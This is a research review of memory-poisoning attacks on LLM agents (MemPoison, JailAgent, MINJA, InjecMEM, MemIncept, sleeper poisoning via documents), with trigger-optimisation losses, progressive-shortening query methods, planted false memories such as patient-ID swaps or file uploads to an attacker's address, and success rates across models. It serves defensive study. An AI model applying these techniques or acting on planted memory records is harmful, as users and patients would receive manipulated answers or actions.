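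Hongtao Wang and colleagues identify three ways in which this breaks AgentPoison. The LLM may drop the trigger because it seems unrelated to the rest of the text. It may save the trigger and the harmful content as two separate facts, so that a triggered request retrieves only the harmless one. Or it may reword the trigger, so that the record's embedding is no longer close to those of triggered requests.

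The tests used a version of AgentPoison that could plant records only through conversation. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer followed the planted content. On the personal assistant, the success rate fell from 72% with verbatim storage to 31% with A-Mem and 2% with either LangMem or Mem0. On the medical and financial agents, it was 8% or less with all three systems. Gowda also found that AgentPoison's retrieval rate fell to zero with Mem0.

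The MemPoison attack adds two objectives to deal with this. The first is to keep the trigger and the harmful content together. The attacker writes them as one statement whose parts depend on each other, so a system looking for self-contained facts is likely to save them together. The second is to make the trigger resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, because LLMs tend to copy names exactly when they rephrase a text. The attacker scores candidate triggers with a separate model that recognises names.

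The other two objectives are close relatives of AgentPoison's losses. One draws texts that contain the trigger together. The other keeps them away from ordinary texts:

L_iso = (1 / (B·N)) Σ_i Σ_n max(0, δ − ‖E(T(τ, s_i)) − c_n‖),

where T(τ, s_i) is a statement that connects the trigger τ with one of B sample texts s_i, and the c_n are again cluster centres. AgentPoison's uniqueness loss keeps improving as the distance grows. This one stops at zero once every text is at least δ from every centre, which leaves the search free to work on the other objectives.

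Hongtao Wang and colleagues gave each agent 2,000 legitimate records and planted one malicious record through a single exchange. Across the three agents and three memory systems, the planted record ranked first for 79% to 98% of triggered requests, and the agent followed it in 77% to 95%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no more than four points. Retrieval stayed above 95% when the personal assistant's memory was increased to 7,000 legitimate records.

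Keeping the two parts together matters most. Simply placing the same trigger next to the harmful content reduced retrieval with Mem0 to zero on all three agents. Removing the name objective reduced retrieval to between 40% and 72%. Three-token triggers worked best, and the memory system more often paraphrased or shortened triggers of four or five tokens.

The trigger still has to appear in the later request or in other text the agent processes with it. Hongtao Wang and colleagues suggest that a web page or shared document could supply it without changing the user's words. They also propose fitting the trigger to words the victim is likely to use. But they measured their success rates on test queries that already contained the trigger. MemPoison solves the rewriting problem, but the attacker must still find a way to deliver the trigger without editing the user's prompt.

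The model that decides what to remember can block the attack. Hongtao Wang and colleagues tested MemPoison on Hermes, an open-source agent in which the same model answers requests and writes the memories. The attack succeeded in every trial with three of the seven models tested and in 71% of trials with GPT-5.4. With Claude Opus 4.6, which saved the planted content only 20% of the time, it succeeded in 12%. In the earlier tests, where a separate system wrote the memories and Claude only answered requests, the success rate was 88%. Claude was much better at refusing to store the planted content than at ignoring it after retrieval.

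## JailAgent: an attack built from the words of the user's own query

AgentPoison and MemPoison need someone to get a trigger into the victim's request. Mao and colleagues presented JailAgent at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. Their attack instead takes its trigger from words the user has already typed. It identifies which of those words most influence the answer, builds planted records around them, and trains a small model to prefer the planted text.

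### The attacker's access and aim

The attacker can read the agent's memory store and add a few records to it, but has no direct access to the core model, the LLM that does the agent's reasoning. As a substitute, the attacker runs a shadow model locally, gives it the same prompt, and reads the probability of each token it generates. Mao and colleagues don't name the shadow model they used. They acknowledge that the attack may weaken when the agent's model is a complete black box.

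Access to the memory store is also a strong assumption. *MAFIA* (2026), which develops an attack that uses only queries, argues that outside users of a deployed agent rarely have database privileges.

A jailbreak normally tries to make a model produce content it should refuse to produce, whereas JailAgent aims for unintended actions that still lead to the correct result. The formal version of this aim is

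π* = argmax_π E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t)],

where π is the agent's way of choosing actions, R(s_t) is the reward at step t, and γ makes later rewards count for less. This is the standard objective of reinforcement learning, and the attacker is supposed to manipulate R. But no reward appears anywhere in the method itself, so the formula doesn't explain how the attack works.

### Finding the words that matter

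JailAgent first splits the user's request into noun phrases and verb phrases with a standard parser. It then hides one phrase at a time and uses two quantities to measure how the shadow model's output changes.

One is the change in log-probability. For a request x and an output y of T tokens,

L(x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | y_1 … y_{t−1}, x),

ΔL(g) = L(x) − L(x with phrase g hidden).

A large ΔL means that the model becomes much less confident in its output without the phrase.

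The other is an approximate Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It covers the alternatives the model considered at each step as well as the token it chose:

D(g) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v P_t(v) log( P_t(v) / (Q_t(v) + ε) ).

P_t and Q_t are the model's predictions at step t with and without the phrase. The attack approximates the calculation by including only the most likely tokens that the model reports, rather than every token v in the vocabulary. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a token is missing from the list for Q_t.

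The importance of a phrase is a weighted sum of the two, after a normalisation N that puts them on a comparable scale:

I(g) = α·N(ΔL(g)) + β·N(D(g)), with α = β = 0.5.

Suppose the clinician asks how many patients received aspirin last year, and the output is a single token, the name of the database table to search. With the full question, the shadow model gives "prescriptions" a probability of 0.8 and "diagnoses" 0.2. The table shows what happens when the attacker hides each phrase. The numbers are invented. Mao and colleagues don't specify the normalisation, so N here divides each value by the largest in its column.

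| Hidden phrase | New probability of "prescriptions" | ΔL | D | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "aspirin" | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| "how many patients" | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| "last year" | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

For "aspirin", ΔL is ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69, and D is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.33.

The choice of ε can matter a lot. If a candidate with probability 0.5 drops off the second list and ε is one in a million, that candidate alone adds about 6.6 to the sum, roughly twenty times the whole divergence for "aspirin". The published settings don't include a value for ε.

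JailAgent keeps the two highest-scoring phrases and repeats the test on the individual tokens inside them, selecting up to four from each. Starting with phrases saves time because the questions for MIMIC-III average 126 tokens, and hiding every token in turn would take many more runs of the shadow model. The selected tokens become the trigger. In the example, they would come from "aspirin" and "how many patients".

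### Poisoned pairs and the reranker

The attacker then builds a planted record from the same request. Its key is the user's question with the important words replaced by synonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. A key for the clinician's question might ask about acetylsalicylic acid instead of aspirin. The value comes from antonyms of the important words or from a prepared list of dangerous modifiers. Many words, such as aspirin, have no antonym, so the attack uses word lists written for the task instead.

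The attacker also uses these pairs to train a reranker, a model that scores candidate texts so that the attacker can pick the highest-scoring one. Each training example combines a context with one poisoned text and one benign text from the agent's real memory. The published settings use 30 contexts, each with four poisoned and 12 benign texts.

An existing sentence encoder turns the context and a candidate into one vector, and a small two-layer network converts the vector into a score s. Training minimises the pairwise loss

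L(θ) = −E[log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here s⁺ is the score of the poisoned text, s⁻ the score of the benign one, and θ the network's parameters. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the poisoned text leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Only the difference counts, so the reranker learns to put poisoned text first without learning any absolute standard. The encoder stays fixed while the small network learns, which makes training quick enough to repeat for each new request. (An appendix describes the training as end-to-end, which would normally mean that the encoder changes as well.)

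When the agent runs, an LLM generates ten candidate answers at a setting that makes them varied. The reranker scores all ten, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the final output.

### Four losses for the trigger

In the last stage, which Mao and colleagues call constraint tightening, the attacker runs the trigger's M tokens through BERT, an older language model, to get an embedding vector for each token. The attacker scales these vectors, e_1 to e_M, to length 1 and then adjusts them to reduce a weighted sum of four losses.

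**Particularity** moves the trigger away from ordinary memory content:

L_par = (1/M) Σ_p max_q cos(e_p, C_q).

The C_q are the centres of three clusters of benign records. This serves the same purpose as AgentPoison's uniqueness loss, but uses only the nearest centre.

**Clustering** keeps the trigger's own tokens together, with ē as their average:

L_clu = (1/M) Σ_p ‖e_p − ē‖².

In the two-dimensional example, the centres are the honest records at 0, 20 and 40 degrees. Two trigger vectors at 88 and 92 degrees would have a particularity loss of 0.64 and a clustering loss of 0.001. Two vectors at 20 degrees would have a clustering loss of 0 but a particularity loss of 1, the worst possible.

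**Separability** measures retrieval directly:

L_sep = −(ρ_poi − ρ_ben),

where ρ_poi is the share of retrieval hits that are planted records and ρ_ben the share that are benign. A hit rate changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient descent can't reduce this loss directly, and the method's description doesn't explain what the attacker does instead.

**Margin** requires the planted record to win by a clear distance:

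L_mar = (1/M) Σ_p max(0, δ − (Sim(e_p, K_poi) − max_k Sim(e_p, k))).

K_poi is the planted entry, k ranges over the benign ones, and Sim is cosine similarity. If δ is 0.1, for example, a trigger vector whose similarity is 0.80 to the planted entry and 0.75 to the nearest benign entry has a loss of 0.05. The loss is zero once the gap between the two similarities reaches 0.1. The list of hyperparameters omits δ and the weights of the four losses, so anyone trying to reproduce the attack would have to guess them.

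### How often it worked

Mao and colleagues tested JailAgent on three agents, ReAct-UALA, EHRAgent and VideoAgent, with seven core models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 3.0 Pro and ERNIE 3.5, which they ran only with ReAct-UALA. The tests covered 51 combinations of model and dataset, using eight datasets with 4,507 questions. The attacks they compared with JailAgent include AgentPoison, BadChain and PAIR. PAIR uses an attacking LLM to rewrite the prompt repeatedly.

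The paper reports three success rates. The first, retrieval success, is the share of cases in which the agent retrieved poisoned data. For the second, an LLM reads the agent's log and decides whether the agent performed the disturbed actions the attack intended. For the third, at least five human experts inspect each log and settle disagreements by discussion or majority vote. The table gives the range of the third rate across models.

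| Dataset | Agent | Questions | JailAgent | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ReAct-UALA | 500 | 30.6–39.2% | 26.2–34.0% |
| MMLU | ReAct-UALA | 570 | 31.6–65.8% | 28.8–57.5% |
| StrategyQA | ReAct-UALA | 229 | 48.9–72.5% | 45.0–61.6% |
| EgoSchema | VideoAgent | 500 | 42.8–49.6% | 35.8–41.8% |
| NExT-QA | VideoAgent | 570 | 50.5–59.8% | 46.3–53.9% |
| MIMIC-III | EHRAgent | 580 | 45.3–65.0% | 41.6–65.5% |
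| TREQS | EHRAgent | 978 | 45.9–67.0% | 44.6–65.9% |
| eICU | EHRAgent | 580 | 76.7–91.4% | 70.7–82.6% |

(NExT-QA contains questions about short everyday videos, and TREQS contains questions about medical tables.)

ERNIE 3.5 had the lowest rate, on HotpotQA, and GPT-4o had the highest, on eICU. The dataset mattered more than the model, since GPT-4o's results ranged from 33.0% on HotpotQA to 91.4% on eICU. More capable models were not safer, as GPT-5 had a higher rate than GPT-3.5 on seven of the datasets and the same rate on HotpotQA. All seven models have since been superseded, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

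JailAgent had the highest human-judged success rate of the four attacks in 46 of the 51 combinations. It beat AgentPoison in 49, and its average lead over AgentPoison across all 51 was 5.7 percentage points. Some of the individual leads are too small to be reliable, because a success rate near 60% on 570 questions has a standard error of about two points and there were no repeated runs. The consistency across combinations is better evidence that JailAgent scores higher on this measure.

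Mao and colleagues emphasise relative gains, which are larger than the differences in percentage points. They report that JailAgent outperformed AgentPoison by 21.97% in retrieval for GPT-5 on MMLU, where the rate rose from 57.54% to 70.18%, or 12.6 percentage points. Likewise, the 34.2% gain on EgoSchema is a rise from 39.8% to 53.4%.

The paper's summary score, "ALL", is even harder to interpret because it averages the three success rates with the agent's accuracy and its completion rate, the share of tasks it finishes without an interruption or error. The average weights each dataset by its number of questions. JailAgent scores 63.1 with GPT-5 on ReAct-UALA, but the same agent would score about 30 just from answering questions with no attack. About a third of JailAgent's 7.7-point lead over AgentPoison on this score comes from accuracy and completion. An attacker may well want to preserve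 both, but readers can't treat 63.1 as a success rate.

PAIR's retrieval success rate of 50.7% for GPT-5 on MMLU is puzzling, because PAIR changes the prompt and plants no records. The store may already have held planted records during PAIR's trials, or the measure may count more than its definition suggests.

### What each part contributes

In the ablation tests, Mao and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The table shows the human-judged success rates with GPT-4o.

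| Part removed | StrategyQA | MIMIC-III | EgoSchema |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 56.2% | 45.2% |
| Change in log-probability | 50.7% | 51.6% | 37.4% |
| KL divergence | 55.9% | 52.8% | 39.2% |
| Particularity loss | 59.8% | 54.1% | 42.6% |
| Clustering loss | 57.6% | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| Separability loss | 55.0% | 53.8% | 38.6% |
| Margin loss | 49.8% | 52.2% | 40.4% |
| 80% of candidate answers | 56.3% | 50.7% | 38.2% |
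| 80% of reranker training data | 48.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |

Cutting the reranker's training data did the most damage on all three datasets. The agent also solved fewer questions, with its share on MIMIC-III falling from 55.5% to 38.6%. This fits a reranker that chooses the agent's output, since a poorly trained one would choose bad answers. But retrieval success also fell, from 65.2% to 49.5%, and a model that picks among finished answers shouldn't affect which records the agent has already retrieved. The training data may therefore have had a second use, perhaps as the source of the planted records.

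Removing any single loss left most of the attack's success intact. Mao and colleagues plot the embeddings with and without all four losses, but they give no success rate for the attack with none of them. They also never remove the reranker entirely. The most informative baseline would be a store that contains only the paraphrased records, but they don't test it.

The paper also presents speed as an advantage. JailAgent took 52 seconds per successful attack on ReAct-UALA, 63 on EHRAgent and 35 on VideoAgent. AgentPoison took 92, 103 and 59 seconds, and PAIR took between 262 and 385. An AgentPoison attacker optimises a trigger once and can reuse it in any number of requests, so the time per success falls with each use, while JailAgent analyses each request afresh. How fair the comparison is to AgentPoison therefore depends on how many requests its optimisation time was spread over, and that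 number isn't given.

### How far memory access goes

A planted record can influence what the core model writes, but it can't make the agent generate ten answers, pass them to a different model and return the one that model selects. For that, the attacker would have to change the agent's code or control the service through which it calls its LLM.

The published agents have no obvious weakness for an attacker to exploit. Shi and colleagues designed EHRAgent to run the code that its model writes. VideoAgent returns its model's prediction once the model rates its information as sufficient. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) describes ReAct-UALA, which estimates how uncertain it is about an answer and uses a search tool only when the uncertainty is too high. One version samples nine extra answers, but only to count how many differ from the main one.

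An attacker who could install a reranker would already control the agent's output, and so could replace the answer without planting records.

Mao and colleagues state that the reranker selects the final output from answers generated at run time. If they ran the attack as described, this rules out a version that needs less access, in which the attacker uses the reranker privately to choose the most promising poisoned text and then plants it. The training data do suit that version, since they compare poisoned texts with real memory entries.

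In the ablations, reducing the candidate answers from ten to two lowered human-judged success by 5.5 to 7 points, so reranking helped, but most of the success remained. Planted records may therefore account for much of it. A trial with one candidate, where the reranker has nothing to choose between, would show how much memory access achieves on its own.

The optimised trigger raises a separate problem because JailAgent adjusts vectors without changing the request's words. When the agent later encodes the same question with the same encoder, it gets the same embedding as it would without the attack. AgentPoison avoids this by adding words to the request, which moves its embedding.

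In the two-dimensional example, the clinician's question stays at 25 degrees even if the attacker changes a private copy of its embedding. If the losses moved the copy to 90 degrees and the attacker planted a record there, the record's cosine with the real question would be 0.42, lower than those of all three honest records. A close paraphrase, like the earlier planted record at 27 degrees, would rank first without any optimisation. The synonym-based keys are therefore enough to explain how an agent could retrieve planted records, and the particularity loss, if anything, would make retrieval less likely.

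Yet the ablations show that removing a loss reduces retrieval. Without the margin loss, for example, retrieval fell from 73.8% to 60.3% for GPT-4o on StrategyQA, so the optimised vectors must have affected the results somehow. The attacker might have used them to select planted records, or the test system might have searched memory with them instead of the user's question. The second would require control of the retriever. Mao and colleagues don't make clear which happened.

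It is also unclear what the agents searched. Mao and colleagues don't specify whether EHRAgent used its original edit distance or an embedding retriever, as in the AgentPoison tests. A key that copies the question and changes a word or two could also score well under edit distance. Wang and colleagues built VideoAgent to fetch frames from the video in question, and Han and colleagues gave ReAct-UALA Wikipedia and Google Search. Neither design includes a store of past cases, so someone must have added one for the attack to poison. Results on an added memory show what could happen to agents of this kind, but they don't show that the original systems have the weakness.

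JailAgent's retrieval success on MIMIC-III varied with the core model, from 49.0% with Gemini 3.0 Pro to 70.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The core model should have little direct effect on retrieval, because EHRAgent looks up past questions before that model writes any code. When Chen and colleagues changed EHRAgent's core model and kept the same type of retriever, AgentPoison's retrieval success moved by only about one point. Different models solve different questions and so leave different records in memory, which might account for some of the spread in JailAgent's results.

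### Knowing the query in advance

Both the planted key and the shadow model's analysis start from the user's question, so the attacker has to know or closely guess it before the agent searches its memory.

Mao and colleagues say the attack adapts in real time to the current prompt. But in an ordinary deployment, the agent starts its search as soon as the request arrives, so an attacker who intercepted the request would have to analyse it, train the reranker and plant a record before the search finished. At the reported 35 to 63 seconds per success, this would probably be far too slow, unless most of that time was spent running the agent itself. The researchers acknowledge possible delays in large real-time systems, but they treat them as a matter of how much computation the attack needs.

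Preparing records ahead of time is more plausible. Hospital staff may ask the same question about prescriptions every month, and an attacker who can read the memory store can see which questions have come up before. Knowing the exact query is a great advantage, as it was in Ben-Tov and Sharif's search experiments. The JailAgent experiments don't test whether a record made for one question also works for a later question with different wording, so the success rates apply only to an attacker who already knows the question.

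Two defences that inspect the prompt lowered the attack's success, as judged by humans, by less than four points. But while the attacker no longer has to insert a trigger, they do have to learn the user's request beforehand.

### Correct answers and disturbed reasoning

The published example comes from VideoAgent. The question is which tool a person in a video mainly used, and the correct option is a rake. The frame descriptions mention the rake twice and a stapler once, though a stapler is out of place in the field where the scene is set. JailAgent plants a record containing the claim that the person really used a mysterious tool that no frame shows. In its reasoning, the agent identifies the rake, starts to speculate about an unseen tool that shaped the outcome, and then chooses the rake.

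In the AgentPoison run on the same question, the planted record exaggerates the importance of the stapler. The agent notes that the stapler appears only once and is unlikely to be the main tool, points out that the rake appears twice, and answers correctly. The run still counted as a successful attack on all three measures. Mao and colleagues use the two runs to show that JailAgent disrupts reasoning more deeply, and in this instance it does. But the example also shows that the threshold for success was low, since the AgentPoison run met it even though the agent answered correctly.

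The text planted in the JailAgent run is a full paragraph of false explanation. The described procedure produces antonyms and dangerous modifiers, so another step must have turned them into prose.

The accuracy figures could help show how often the attack changed an answer, but their definition is confusing. Mao and colleagues describe accuracy as performance in normal conditions without an attack, yet they report a separate figure for every attack. For GPT-5 on MMLU, they report 50.35% for PAIR and 72.28% for the agent with no attack. PAIR works only by rewriting prompts, so it can't lower accuracy on prompts it hasn't rewritten, and the measurements probably come from the attacked runs.

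If so, JailAgent hardly affected the number of correct answers. Across the 51 combinations, accuracy never fell more than 4 points below the unattacked agent's, and it sometimes rose slightly. With GPT-5 on StrategyQA, the experts judged 65.9% of attacks successful, while 79.9% of answers were correct. At least 45.8% of the runs must then have been both judged successful and answered correctly. If the accuracy figures instead come from separate clean runs, they don't measure the attack's effect on answers.

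This agrees with the stated aim of keeping the final result correct, and it means that the 91% for eICU is not the share of clinicians who would have received a wrong answer. Disturbed reasoning can still do harm, for example if a clinician relies on the explanation, or if an agent that runs code deletes data on its way to a correct count. Chen and colleagues tested specifically for a command to delete data. The JailAgent results don't list the disturbed actions that the judges looked for in each agent, so readers can't tell how many would have mattered to a user.

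The JailAgent paper also doesn't report how often the LLM judge flags logs from unattacked runs. EHRAgent on GPT-4o solved only 49.7% of the eICU questions without an attack, and the log of a failed attempt may contain strange reasoning even when nothing was poisoned. In two combinations, the judge found more successful attacks than there were poisoned retrievals. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, for instance, the attack success rate was 35.6% and the poisoned retrieval rate was 34.8%. Either the judge flagged some reasoning that no planted record had influenced, or the reranker caused those successes without a planted record. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by running each task with and without the attack, and counting a success only if the clean run was safe and the poisoned run took the attacker's chosen action.

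## How attackers plant records without write access to memory

AgentPoison and JailAgent both assume that the attacker can write to the memory store. Outsiders rarely can, but the agent regularly writes to its own memory, and an attacker may be able to get it to write the planted record. Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which entries reach an agent's memory. The attacks in this section either use the agent's normal input box or place text in something the agent reads while working for someone else.

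### MINJA: poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

Dong and colleagues presented the MINJA attack at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent with shared memory and can only send queries and read the answers.

If the attacker wants the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data, patient A's ID is the victim term and patient B's ID is the target term. In the ideal planted record, the key would be an ordinary question about A and the value would be reasoning that looks up B. The agent has to produce this record itself, but if the attacker simply asks about A, the agent will look up A.

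MINJA handles this with bridging steps, which are reasoning steps that falsely justify the switch. Here, the bridge is the claim that the hospital now keeps A's data under B's ID. It comes at the start of the stored reasoning, so a model that imitates the record will repeat the claim before doing anything else. The attacker doesn't know what the victim will ask, so the bridge has to work for any question about A.

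The attacker gets the agent to write the bridge by adding an indication prompt to an ordinary question about A. The prompt is a short chain of statements that leads the agent to assert the bridge and then look up B. The agent saves the episode, but the record isn't very useful yet because its key contains the added statements as well as the question, so a clinician's normal question will match it less closely.

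The attacker therefore sends the question again without the last of the added statements. The retriever finds the previous episode, which is almost identical, and the model follows it as a worked example, so the agent reaches the same false conclusion with less prompting. The attacker then removes another statement and repeats the process, a technique that Dong and colleagues call progressive shortening. After four or five rounds, the attacker is sending only a normal question about A, the agent still looks up B, and the record of that exchange is the one the attacker wanted to plant.

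The attacker does this with many different questions about A, so that some planted records will resemble whatever the victim asks. When a clinician later requests A's prescriptions, the agent retrieves some of these records, repeats the false claim and returns B's prescriptions.

The attack also requires the agent to save the attacker's episodes. If the agent uses user feedback to select which episodes to save, this is not much of an obstacle, because the attacker is the user giving the feedback. In the experiments, EHRAgent saved every episode, including unsuccessful ones.

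### How well MINJA worked

Dong and colleagues tested EHRAgent, RAP and a question-answering (QA) agent that they built for the purpose. For each combination of agent, model and dataset, they ran nine experiments with different pairs of victim and target terms. The attacker used 15 questions per pair, mixed in random order with 50 questions from ordinary users. The researchers then sent 30 new questions containing the victim term. (For the QA agent, the numbers were 10, 30 and 10.)

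Injection success is the share of the attacker's questions for which the agent produced the intended false reasoning, and attack success is the same measure for the victim's questions.

| Agent and dataset | Model | What the attacker swaps | Injection success | Attack success | Range across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | Patients | 95.6% | 57.0% | 43–77% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | Medications | 98.5% | 90.0% | 87–97% |
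| RAP, WebShop | GPT-4 | Products | 96.3% | 77.4% | 57–97% |
| RAP, WebShop | GPT-4o | Products | 99.3% | 98.9% | 93–100% |
| QA agent, MMLU | GPT-4 | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% | 40–100% |
| QA agent, MMLU | GPT-4o | Answer letters | 100% | 68.9% | 30–100% |

On average, injection succeeded 98.2% of the time and the attack 76.8% of the time. Injection is easier because each shortened question is nearly the same as the one before it, which makes the right example easy to retrieve, but the victim's question may be worded quite differently from anything the attacker asked.

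The MMLU results show that the attack can control the agent more than they show a realistic harm. Whenever a question contains a chosen word, the attack shifts the correct answer by four letters. MMLU options run from A to D, so the agent returns a letter that isn't an option, and most users would notice.

MINJA lowered average performance on questions without the victim term by less than two percentage points on the medical and shopping tasks, but by 10 points on MMLU. The reported changes for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are identical for all nine pairs, so one set of figures may be a copying error. Retrieving eight examples per question instead of five reduced the MMLU loss to 4.4 points, probably because more of the examples were then legitimate.

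The attack also worked with six embedding models on EHRAgent, and with DeepSeek-R1 as the QA agent's model. Dong and colleagues tried using GPT-4o to detect the attacker's queries, and the results varied widely between agents.

### Legitimate records can crowd out the planted ones

These experiments used small memories. EHRAgent started with four records, then received 50 legitimate questions and 15 from the attacker. Planted records therefore made up at least a fifth of the store, a far larger share than in the AgentPoison tests.

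Dong and colleagues varied the number of legitimate questions for three pairs per dataset, keeping the number of attack questions the same.

| Legitimate questions | MIMIC-III | eICU | WebShop (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

On MIMIC-III, attack success fell by more than half, but it stayed high on the other two datasets. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because MIMIC-III questions are short and have a similar structure for every patient. Two questions about a first recorded weight may differ only in the ID number, which probably has little effect on the embedding. As the memory fills up, more legitimate questions about other patients can outrank the planted ones for the four places in the model's input. Drug and product names are more distinctive, so a question that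 includes one is more likely to retrieve records containing the same name.

The MIMIC-III result casts doubt on whether MINJA is a practical attack, because a hospital's agent could collect 100 questions quickly. The low retrieval rate that Gowda measured for MINJA in a larger memory adds to this doubt. An attacker could respond by planting more records, but this would take more queries and be easier to notice. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) re-tests MINJA on medical-record agents with legitimate records already in memory.

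An earlier attack on the same memory also makes a later one less likely to succeed. When the researchers planted records for one pair and then attacked a second, success on the second pair fell from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70% on eICU.

### The shared-memory assumption

MINJA depends on the victim's agent retrieving records from the attacker's sessions. If every user had a private memory, the attacker could poison only their own.

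Dong and colleagues give two replies. The first is that shared memory is common. Several research agents do use it, but that doesn't establish how many deployed products do.

The second is that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, which they consider far more feasible than getting the system-level access that earlier attacks require. They are probably right, but hijacking an account makes this a different attack. Someone who controls a clinician's account can already read whatever the clinician can and instruct the agent directly. Poisoning the memory would still help the attacker, since the planted records could remain after the clinician regains control. But the attacker would have to hijack a separate account for each private memory, whereas one account is enough to reach everyone who uses a shared memory.

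Even with shared memory, who counts as an "ordinary user" depends on the setting. Anyone may be able to open an account with an online shop, but normally only staff can use a hospital's record system, so an attacker there would be an insider or someone with a stolen login.

Limits on how many queries each user can send might also help. Dong and colleagues argue that several attackers could get around these limits by working together, but they do recommend that developers use separate memories and strong user authentication, both of which would make MINJA considerably harder to carry out.

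### Fewer queries, or queries that look harmless

MINJA needs a series of exchanges, and the early ones contain obviously false statements. Two other attacks each address one of these weaknesses.

InjecMEM plants a record in a single interaction with the agent. Tian and colleagues divide the planted text into an anchor, which contains the topic cues that get the record retrieved, and a command, which steers the model toward a fixed output. The attacker can't know where the record will appear in a future prompt or what will surround it, so the attacker uses gradients from one or more models to optimise the command over many artificial prompt layouts and positions. This requires models whose internals the attacker can read, although a command optimised on several models may also work on others. Once the agent stores the text, a later request on the same topic activates it.

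*MemIncept* instead uses several queries that each look harmless. The agent stores ordinary-looking episodes, which cause harm when a related request retrieves them together. In a shop, for example, an attacker might create several plausible purchases in which the agent chose the same brand for different reasons. Together, these records could lead the model to choose that brand again.

The attack searches for such a set with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the better ones, without access to the model's internals. A forward pass looks for queries that together lead the agent to the attacker's outcome. A backward pass keeps these queries close in meaning to the victim's likely requests so that the agent will retrieve them. *MemIncept* reports success rates comparable to those of openly malicious records and higher than those of attacks that plant isolated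 records.

The method still needs a way to get the attacker's queries into a memory the victim uses. The agent must also retrieve enough of the set at once, which may be difficult if it retrieves only three or four records.

### Sleeper memory poisoning through documents

An attacker who can't use the victim's agent may still be able to give it something to read. *Hidden in Memory* (ICML 2026) studies this route, which it calls sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls part of a document, web page, email or code repository that the user asks an assistant to process, but has no access to the model's weights, the memory or the retriever, and takes no part in later conversations.

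In the paper's notation, the user's input is (q, d), where q is the question and d the attached material. The attacker changes only d:

d_adv = d ⊕ P(m).

Here m is a false memory about the user, and P is a reusable template that makes saving m look like the user's own request. The memory might be that the user prefers a certain brand, or that they always want exported files uploaded to a certain address. Unlike MINJA, which plants a worked example for the model to copy, this attack plants a false premise about what the user wants. It also works on a private memory, because the victim's own session writes the entry.

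*Hidden in Memory* uses an automated search to find the template. One LLM proposes a template, a shadow model processes documents that contain it, and an LLM critic explains any failures so that the first LLM can improve the next version. The search produced 30 candidates. The researchers tested these on two further models and used the best one against every target.

The attacker can also reword the false memory to make retrieval more likely. An LLM generates paraphrases, and the attacker picks the one with the highest average cosine similarity to questions the user might ask later. A second check rejects any paraphrase that changes the meaning. This method has much the same objective as GASLITE but produces readable sentences instead of an optimised string.

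### Getting the false memory stored

The experiments used 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances, and 200 concerned actions the agent should take with its tools. In one arrangement, the assistant's model decided what to save by calling a memory tool. In the other, a separate LLM, the memory manager, read the conversation afterwards and decided what to save. The table shows how often the false memory was saved.

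| Model | Personal, model saves | Personal, manager saves | Action, model saves | Action, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

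A separate manager lowered the rate for every model, but usually not by enough to be a defence. Claude was the most resistant. When an attack failed, Claude more often refused openly, while the other models usually ignored the request. The software around the model also matters. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the system prompt, memory tool and document format of a Claude or Gemini assistant.

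The attack relied on an explicit request to save something. In a smaller test with 20 versions of the wording, direct or urgent requests succeeded more than 94% of the time on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, while very brief or indirect mentions of the same information succeeded less than 9% of the time. The models therefore treated text in a document as an instruction from the user, rather than saving every claim they read about the user. Indirect prompt injection exploits the same weakness.

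The researchers also tried 25 documents on each of four live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. These numbers aren't overall success rates for the products, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded against the same model in the laboratory. They do show that the laboratory version mostly matched the live products well, though less so for Gemini. In some runs, Gemini reported saving a memory that never appeared in the user's list.

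*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies a related attack, MemGhost, on personal agents such as OpenClaw. The attacker also wants the agent to save the entry without giving the user any hint of the change.

### From a stored memory to a harmful action

*Hidden in Memory* measured how often false memories resurface in later conversations, using new requests, half related to the false memory and half unrelated. A manager LLM retrieved 90% to 98% of the false memories for related requests and 3% to 18% for unrelated ones.

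Embedding search was less selective for memories about actions. With 40 to 60 memories in the store and the top five retrieved, it returned these for at least 98% of the unrelated requests too, probably because all requests to an agent with tools somewhat resemble operational instructions. It returned false memories about the user's preferences or circumstances for only 3% to 6% of unrelated requests.

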